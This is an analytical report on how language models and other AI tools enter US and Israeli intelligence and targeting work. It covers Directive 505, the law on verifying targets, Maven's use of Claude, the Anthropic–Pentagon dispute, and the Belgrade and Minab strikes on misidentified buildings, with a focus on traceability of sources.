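Only the directive's risk-management rules apply to free public AI that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as anyone else. The directive does not cover AI that a department supplies to an intelligence agency within it, if the AI serves no intelligence purpose and does not run on intelligence networks. Agencies can waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days.

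### What Congress required and who owns the judgement

The legal basis for much of Directive 505 is section 3334m of Title 50 of the US Code. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* reproduces the section's text as of April 2026. Congress gave the Director until 22 December 2024 to set policies on AI, and Directive 505 followed less than four weeks later. The policies must set out how agencies should audit models and what documents an auditor should receive. They must also cover tracking other systems that are affected when a model is retrained or retired. For example, a new translation model might translate an ambiguous word differently from its predecessor, which would affect every tool that relied on it.

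In December 2025 Congress extended the policies, as far as possible, to public models that agencies run on classified systems. It also ordered testing standards proportionate to risk. It named machine translation, object detection and object recognition as common uses. It did not list answering questions or summarising reports, although the wording allows ODNI to add them. Like the directives, the new provisions do not bind operations staff outside the intelligence agencies.

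Congress had already asked whether the older directives gave enough guidance on AI in intelligence. ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7510*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, describes a requirement that the Director brief Congress on this question and include a plan to update the directives if the guidance was insufficient. In an unenacted version, ETO AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, the drafters named Directives 203 and 206 and asked whether they told analysts how to use AI properly, cite it and be open with readers about it.

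ODNI has publicly responded by adding rules alongside the two directives. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list maintained by the Federation of American Scientists, still showed 2015 dates for both directives in July 2026 and included the newer Standard 206-01 and Directive 505.

McMahon (2024) argued in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that Directive 203 should be changed to specify who owns a judgement made with AI. Directive 505 partly addresses this. Agency staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject its recommendations, so they cannot blame the software. But "staff" could mean the analyst who typed the question, the manager who approved the report or the official who chose the model. If the search tool missed the 2019 note because nobody had linked map coordinates to building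 names, each could fairly blame another. Naming one owner would give that person a reason to check what the search had returned, but they could do so only if the software let them see it.

### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that neither civilians nor specially protected objects are being attacked. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not making an effective contribution to military action.

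Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Law of War Manual also tells commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets. A 2023 revision clarified that they must presume people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both military and humanitarian considerations, so what is feasible depends on the time, the danger and the tools at hand. A planner with an hour might not be able to read every file that mentions Building 14, but with a language model that can retrieve from those files, the planner can search them in a few seconds for evidence that the building is a school. This makes it harder to argue that looking for contrary evidence was not feasible, at least for staff who have the software and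 access to the files.

The same software can also produce output that resembles verification but adds no information. If an officer nominates Building 14 from the 2012 record and then asks a model to confirm it, the model may simply restate that record. A useful check needs evidence that does not depend on the nomination, such as a recent image or a new report from someone with access.

Under Article 57, commanders are judged by what they did with the information reasonably available to them. The article does not require citations or an audit log, but without a record of what commanders saw, it is difficult to establish later how they used that information.

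### Military doctrine and the "traceable" principle

American doctrine implements the duty to verify targets through procedures for vetting and validation. The Joint Chiefs' method for estimating collateral damage also begins with determining whether the attacker can positively identify the target. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that an object, defined by both its location and its function, is a lawful military target. Satellite coordinates can locate Building 14 to within metres even when the evidence about its function is fourteen years old. A fluent model answer such as "Building 14 is a barracks" can hide that difference because it covers both location and function in one sentence.

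The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under one of them, "traceable", relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. This concerns the traceability of the system, so a department could satisfy much of the principle by documenting a model's design thoroughly, even if the model gave officers answers with no sources. Tracing a single answer back to a record and forward to a strike requires more, which the principle permits but does not specify.

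The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and it subjects certain autonomous weapons to senior review. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it largely does not apply to language models used for decision support, such as one that suggests a target to an officer who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile.

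The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritized speed, calling for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also called for contracts to allow any lawful use. Its passage on responsible AI was mainly about avoiding ideological tuning and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. With such fast replacement, the model that answered a question in March may be gone by May, so a log that records only the tool's name will not be enough to trace the answer to that model.

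NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review of their methods and sources. Britain's 2022 defence policy is a little more specific, requiring relevant people to understand AI systems "and their outputs" and making the means of understanding them part of the design. A British directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, followed in November 2024 to turn the principles into duties for the people who develop and run the systems. The British wording comes closest to what the officer asking about Building 14 needs because it mentions outputs, but a person may understand an output without being able to open its sources.

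### Bills and statements in late 2026

Bills before Congress in 2026 could change these rules. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a text. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July on the Senate side's AI measures. One of the bill's provisions came from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

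A rule on who has authority over a strike does not ensure that this person sees the relevant evidence. The officer in the Building 14 example has full authority over the decision and can still approve a strike without learning that the 2019 note exists. To prevent that, a law would have to specify what the software must show the person in charge.

The House Intelligence Committee approved a separate intelligence bill on 20 July. It combines more investment in AI with wider oversight powers (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*). Committee approval is an early step, and neither bill had changed the duties of analysts or targeting staff by then.

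Some changes were only to names. By 21 November, the intelligence agencies' website had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the titles of its ethics principles and risk framework, and listed both on a page called *SI Ethics*.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen that month. Voice of America reported that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

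## Reports on systems in use by the United States and Israel

The Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepts and documents on one map, and staff can order a strike from the same screen. It has included language models since late 2024. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws on Pentagon video demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documentation, press reports, and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

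### From a camera to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The project still includes software that recognises objects in images. Staff see the results and act on them through a platform called the Maven Smart System.

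Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Many of these sources used formats that older systems could not exchange, so analysts sometimes compared printouts from separate terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

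Computer-vision models then search the images and video for potential targets, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. An analyst reviews the label. The models work best for things a camera can see. A model can find Building 14 from above and count the trucks outside, but the roof of a classroom looks much like the roof of a dormitory. The claim that the building is a barracks has to come from another source, such as the 2012 record.

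In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user selects a detected object and compares the time to strike, distance and fuel of the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. An algorithm can rank these options. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief later put the number of replaced systems at "six, eight, ten". Having fewer transfers reduces copying errors, but it may also leave fewer people in a position to ask where a detection came from.

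### The language-model layer

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). According to the documentation that CSIS reviewed, AIP provides several tools. Maven Threads works with documents that the user uploads. Maven Agent Studio offers interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets staff build and release functions that use a language model, with no need to write code. Another feature helps officials work out which intelligence they may share with allies, and includes a library of disclosure policies that uses a language model.

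An investigator would need different records for each of these tools. If an officer uploads only the 2012 record to Maven Threads, the answer will not take the 2019 note into account, and the investigator would need the list of uploads to see that the note was missing. An assistant that runs its own searches leaves no such list unless the software saves each search. A function built in Logic might label hundreds of buildings using one stored instruction, so the investigator would need the wording of that instruction on the day the buildings were labeled.

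Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 shows a similar use, in which an assistant reads detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. Such an assistant relies on labels that another model assigned. If the first model mistook school buses for troop carriers, the second could describe a pattern of troop movements, and a reader would have to trace that description back through both models to the image to find the error.

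### Figures on users, data and speed

Officials and Palantir have published more about Maven's size and speed than about its accuracy. Two of the figures below concern the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a White House count of targets. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a comparison of planning times that Palantir's chief technology officer made in a television interview.

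| Figure | Who states it |
|---|---|
| More than 20,000 users in May 2025 | Earlier reports, cited by CSIS |
| Roughly 80,000 users in 2026 | CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months |
| 179 data sources at Central Command in 2024 | Manson |
| Targeting ten times faster with computer vision, and a further five times faster with language models | An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, speaking to Manson |
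| About 20 people matching the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war | An assessment of army exercises in 2023–2024, quoted by CSIS |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | CSIS |
| More than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days | The White House, cited by Klare |
| Planning 1,000 strikes for one day: formerly 50 people for two weeks, now one person for four hours | Sankar, reported by Stan |

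Assuming 40-hour weeks, Sankar's comparison is between 4,000 hours of work by 50 people over two weeks and four hours by a single planner, who would be a thousand times as productive. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds per strike. The planner could not open the sources behind each target in that time, though other staff presumably review the plan.

Use of the system is still spreading, and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). There is much less evidence on the effects of AI targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, which increased. The finding concerns early experiments, before language models were added to Maven, and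 the increase could have other causes, such as a larger number of strikes.

### What Claude did in the Iran war

When the war began, Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on classified networks. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Maven.

The boldest report comes from the Washington Post. Citing two people, the newspaper reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). This describes Maven as a whole, so the coordinates may have come from a sensor or a database, and the ranking from an older algorithm, rather than from Claude. Klare likewise describes a combined system, in which commanders can ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or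 senior officers, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists once damage reports come in.

The Wall Street Journal's wording attributes more to the model itself. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean proposing a site to attack, or finding every mention of a known site in a collection of reports.

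*AI in Iran*, an analysis by the defence market research firm Forecast International, describes a smaller role for Claude. Drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi, it says Claude coordinated other software modules and did not recommend targets directly. It notes that the software for combining data and estimating damage is older than language models, so Maven could presumably work without Claude, with more manual steps. It also says that its description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a report by the BBC's Spanish service in Prensa Libre, says the Pentagon had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, which is consistent with either account.

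Some of the disagreement may be about words. Suppose an officer asks an assistant built on Claude for the ten most important radar sites, and the assistant runs a ranking function and prints the result. One witness could say that Claude ranked the targets, and another that it passed on a list. An investigator would need the reports and the prompt if Claude did the ranking, but the algorithm's inputs and weights if the function did.

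The Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school in Minab as a target. It also noted that a Pentagon inquiry, still unpublished, leaves AI's role unresolved.

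### Source links and logs

Little is public about whether Maven shows users where an answer came from. CSIS lists the system's baseline capabilities and language-model tools but mentions no citations, saved search results or logs of prompts. The human review of computer-vision labels could produce a valuable record if the software saves who accepted each label and when, but CSIS does not report whether the software does this.

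Palantir's 2023 demonstration of AIP for defence customers advertised a secure digital record of operations. The public documentation for its commercial software describes audit logs and a tool for tracing a dataset back to its source data, so the company has much of the technology needed for traceability. The public does not know which of these functions run in the classified version, whether the logs include the passages a model received, how long the logs are kept, or whether an officer can open a source with a click.

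### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of service, which the Pentagon had accepted, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In renegotiations in early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

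The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that Claude lacks human judgement and that using it autonomously could have many unintended consequences. The Pentagon holds that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, which leaves the department to judge, at least at first, what the law allows. Anthropic's position would have let a company interpret its own terms while a customer was at war. As reported, neither position required a model to give sources for its answers. The Soufan Center thought that the use of Claude in Iran did not necessarily break either of Anthropic's restrictions.

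Particular incidents worsened the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Officials pointed to Claude's use in the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and to an answer that Amodei had supposedly given them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson called that account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign companies. Hours later, Central Command used Claude in the attack on Iran.

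The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continued use of Claude. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

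By then the Pentagon had replaced most of its Claude-based systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But according to a Russian-language summary, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military staff and contractors, said that Claude was still in active use for data analysis in the last days of September. Both statements could be true if the late use was part of the remaining 10 percent. The Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Claude.

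According to Michael, Maven's users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Sankar said that the department as a whole also has Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people who build applications choose which model to use. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake. He said that users liked the new ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he did not compare how accurately the models cite their sources.

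In November, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) described an interview in which Sankar said that Palantir still works with Anthropic.

### What a supplier can see

To enforce limits on how customers use its model, a supplier needs to know what they do with it. An AI company can check requests on its ordinary commercial service for signs of misuse. But classified networks are cut off from the internet, and military users accessed Claude through Palantir's software. Anthropic told the San Francisco court in March 2026 that it could not read military users' prompts or shut the model down remotely. Anthropic would therefore have had to learn of any forbidden use from the Pentagon, Palantir or the press.

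Suppliers are therefore poorly placed to audit classified use. Anthropic or OpenAI can document how it trained and tested a model and help explain why a given version tends to make a certain error. But the government and its contractors hold the record of what an officer asked about Building 14 and which documents the model read. The Soufan Center raised a related doubt about whether anyone would enforce the limits in the contract OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon as Anthropic's was collapsing.

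### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Five unnamed people told the Washington Post that Israel's military also uses Maven (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The military is better known for its own systems, Lavender and Gospel, which Israeli intelligence staff described to reporters during the war in Gaza. These systems recommend targets and are not language models, but the reports about them contain the most detailed public testimony on how officers check a machine's suggestions.

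Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli army has acknowledged the system, and in November 2023 its website described automatic tools that produce targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that a target-producing system generated 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas staff had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

Lavender is software that marks people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software compared Israeli surveillance data about a person with the characteristics of known militants and gave the person a score from 1 to 100. By their account, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on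 a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Their superiors did not require them to find out why the software had marked him or to examine the raw intelligence.

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, based on a manual check of several hundred names for links to Hamas. The check measured the share of marked people who were innocent, which would be about 3,700 of 37,000. Responsible Statecraft calls this a false positive rate, but in statistics that term means the share of innocent people whom a system wrongly marks. A 10 percent false positive rate among the more than two million people of Gaza would mean around 200,000 people wrongly marked. The estimate of 3,700 also depends on how the checkers defined a militant, and some of Abraham's sources said the army had used the term loosely when training the software.

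The Israeli army rejected the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

The two sides partly describe different things. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a score, and officers can spend 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require to be independent. One could test the army's account by checking whether the files contain more than a signature, including evidence that an analyst looked up after Lavender marked the person and the time of each search.

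### Intercepts, language models and translation

In March 2025, +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was building a language model. The unit trained it on a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages because existing models handled spoken Arabic dialects badly. A former intelligence officer who had helped lead the project had described it at a conference in 2024. The model was still in training in the second half of that year, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had started using it. The army declined to answer specific questions.

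Training a language model on intercepts could improve its translations but make its answers harder to trace. When it answered from its training, it would have no recording to cite, and it could mix one person's calls with those of someone with a similar name. The published accounts do not show whether the unit's software also retrieves the calls.

An Associated Press investigation from February 2025 shows why an analyst needs the original words of an intercepted message. It reported that Israel's military used American commercial AI services, including Microsoft's cloud, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that an Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube also means "payment". In one instance the machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person checking it missed the error at first, but the officer happened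 to notice. He said that otherwise people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

The same officer described a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" that was attached to several people's profiles and was the only incriminating evidence in them. It was an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 school pupils. Someone could open the spreadsheet and see what it was. Abraham's sources said they had not needed to check the underlying material in this way with Lavender.

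### The CIA and other American users

The clearest public statements about source links in an intelligence agency's tool concern Osiris, which the CIA developed for unclassified, public and commercial information. The head of the agency's open-source branch told Bloomberg in 2023 that users would be able to see the original source of what they were reading. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, and that it wrote annotated summaries and answered follow-up questions. Source links are easier to provide in Osiris than in Maven, because any user can open a public news article, but an officer who reads a summary of a classified report may not be allowed to open the report.

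The CIA has also built a chatbot that lets analysts question simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to a January 2025 New York Times report. The chatbot's answers are predictions and have no source in the usual sense. The agency could cite the speeches and reports that shaped the simulation, but a reader who came across an unlabeled answer in an assessment might mistake it for reporting on what the real leader thinks.

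Habits are changing quickly on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified platform. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product to the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The intelligence agencies' Directive 505 requires a notice on documents that AI "substantially influenced". If an office with this rule used similar notices, they could end up on nearly every document, and readers would learn to ignore them. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

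### Weighing leaks, demonstrations and denials

Much of the coverage of Claude's use in Iran repeats one Washington Post report, which relied on a few unnamed people. The Decoder, Responsible Statecraft and The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) all relay it. Counting these articles as separate confirmation repeats the mistake that readers made with Curveball's reports. The six officers who described Lavender to Abraham provide stronger evidence, because their accounts overlap and concern work they had done themselves. Their accounts can establish that some units barely checked the names, but hardly how often this happened across the army. The account of the officer who caught the mistranslation establishes even less about frequency, but one such case is enough to show that a human check can miss an error of this kind.

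A company demonstration shows what the company can build or hopes to sell. Palantir's 2023 video of AIP for defence depicted a notional scenario, and CSIS treats it as a guide to the company's plans. Palantir's statements also vary with the occasion. In March 2026 Sankar told Bloomberg that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). In October, after questions about the school in Minab, he said that AI picking the targets was "not what's happening". Both statements can be true if AI proposes targets and people approve them, but we can't learn from either how much those people look at before approving a target.

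Official denials are most useful when they are specific. The Israeli army's statement confirms that Lavender exists and that analysts consult it, which outsiders could not otherwise have assumed. If Central Command kept its prompts and Claude's answers from the first day of the war, it could settle much of the argument over Claude by releasing a redacted sample.

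## Two strikes on misidentified buildings: Belgrade 1999 and Minab 2026

American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, in 2026. According to American officials, the people who approved each strike believed the building was something else. The CIA's director publicly explained the Belgrade mistake within three months. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab, so most details of that strike come from unnamed officials. No public evidence shows that a language model wrote the false description of the school. But in both cases a false description passed through several records and checks before the strike, and a model's wrong answer could pass through them in the same way.

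### How the CIA misplaced an address in Belgrade

During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, the CIA proposed an attack on the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA knew the street address but needed coordinates. On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the coordinates it had been given, which were those of the Chinese embassy, a few hundred metres from the agency. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 people.

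George Tenet, the CIA's director, described the mistakes to the House intelligence committee that July. An intelligence officer had used two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them marked the arms agency or showed the embassy in its current place. The officer therefore estimated the agency's position by comparing addresses on one street with those on another, a technique that soldiers learn for locating places they cannot reach. Tenet said the technique could give a general location but was entirely unsuitable for aiming a bomb. Satellite images did not reveal the error, because the embassy had no visible flag or seal.

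By the time the proposal reached military reviewers, the estimate appeared as a set of coordinates that looked as exact as any other. If the file had stated the method beside the coordinates, a targeting specialist would have known the technique's limits, and the strike would probably not have gone ahead. Citing only the three maps would have helped less, because the maps were real and showed no embassy at that spot.

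### A circular check and a doubt raised by telephone

Staff searched several databases for protected sites near the coordinates and found none. The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, and American officials had visited it there, but nobody had entered the new location in the targeting databases. Reviewers in Europe and Washington also compared the target with information that an imagery analyst had entered based on the same proposal. Tenet called this process circular, because it could only confirm the original estimate.

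When a search finds nothing, the reader has no source to open. The reviewers looking at New Belgrade could have judged their empty result better if it had come with the date when someone last verified the list of embassies. A date on the embassy's old record would not have helped, because they had no reason to open a record for a building across the river. The surest check was to ask someone who had been to the embassy, but according to Tenet nobody who knew its location took part in the review.

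One intelligence officer thought the arms agency was in a different building nearby, though the officer did not know that the proposed target was an embassy. The officer raised the doubt by telephone with working-level colleagues, including staff of the task force in Europe. Tenet said the problem never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six others and praised the one who had raised questions.

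The target's file did not record this dissent. If the officer had been able to attach the doubt to the file, and a rule had prevented approval until someone answered it, the planners would have had to find out where the arms agency really was. The officer could have raised the doubt without knowing anything about the embassy. A log of the telephone calls would have helped only the investigators.

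China rejected the American explanation. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which the United States denied. Tenet spoke for the agency that had made the mistake, but his account was unflattering to it and named particular maps, databases and omissions. He also told the committee that the agencies were speeding up updates to their records of protected sites. The DIA, one of those agencies, supplied the record for Minab 27 years later.

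### The school in Minab and the count of the dead

The war against Iran began on the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. When teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school heard bombs were falling on Tehran, they called parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of it. Missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound at about 10:45, a time The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed to the provincial governor.

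Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. Airwars spent months identifying victims from public material and found the names of 157, the Associated Press reported. They were 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

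*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report by Cohen, gives the highest count, citing Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. But the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of people killed. Since Airwars could name only 123 children, 168 may have started as a total and become a number of children as outlets repeated it. A reader who sees the figure in a news summary cannot tell whether this happened, and an officer reading an undated line in a target file has the same difficulty.

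### The old record and the note from 2019

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command, which was running the war. The label had once been correct. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that when the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to verify the target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

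Newer images existed, and two sources describe several of them: Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises a CNN report, and Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

| Date of image | What it showed | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base inside one compound | Harici |
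| 2016 | A fence between them and a separate entrance for the school | Harici |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Torpey |
| December 2025 | Dozens of children playing in the yard | Harici |

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

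The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder adds that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, so the military had known about this kind of problem for at least a decade.

The age of the images does not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial images already showed a fence and a playground by then. If the targeting staff had pictures of similar quality, they had evidence of a school. They would have either not looked at it closely or been looking for something else, such as the outline of the building they meant to hit.

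Linking the analyst's tool to the target database is the measure most likely to have saved the school. The link would have had to match entries by location or by the target's identifying code, so that anyone opening the record also saw the note. Accurate citations would have made no difference, because a language model could have correctly cited the mistaken DIA record. According to Torpey, the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so public information was enough to cast doubt on the record. Even without the link, a search of public and classified sources for evidence against the target could have revealed the mistake.

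### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The people approving targets knew the record was old. Three sources told CNN in July that MIDB and MARS both showed warnings that information about Iranian targets was out of date and needed an update before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these alerts as part of the software staff used to develop targets. According to Harici, a senior officer had to approve putting a target on a strike list. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

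Analysts had thousands of records to update. They began with moving targets and places that directly threatened American forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order was sensible for the updates but a poor basis for the strike list, because strikes on fixed sites could also wait. Commanders could have held back fixed sites with expired records until someone had checked them. That would have kept the school off the strike list and left commanders with fewer targets on a day when American forces hit more than 1,000.

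Adding the date of observation to each target is therefore not enough. The software used at Minab already displayed something close to that, but the strike still went ahead. A general warning is also less useful when it appears on a large share of the list, because an officer cannot use it to pick out the one base that now contains a school. A requirement to record who overrode the warning, and why, might have made a commander hesitate, and investigators would have known whom to question.

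Fewer people were available to recheck targets. Central Command's team for preventing and assessing civilian harm had shrunk from 10 people to one, and such teams across the department had lost about 90 percent of their staff, according to Torpey. None of their members reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work updating the lists of protected sites. He said staff already knew the lists were out of date.

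Ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, and they might have relied on the same faulty record. The work on protected sites could have helped more, because it starts with locating schools. Someone listing the schools in Minab would have had a reason to include this one even without knowing about the target. In Belgrade, too, an up-to-date list of protected sites would have exposed the error without anyone re-examining the target.

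### From human error to overreliance on AI

Officials who spoke to reporters in March blamed human error, not AI. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were at fault. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven and other AI tools had played, and had received no public answer by September.

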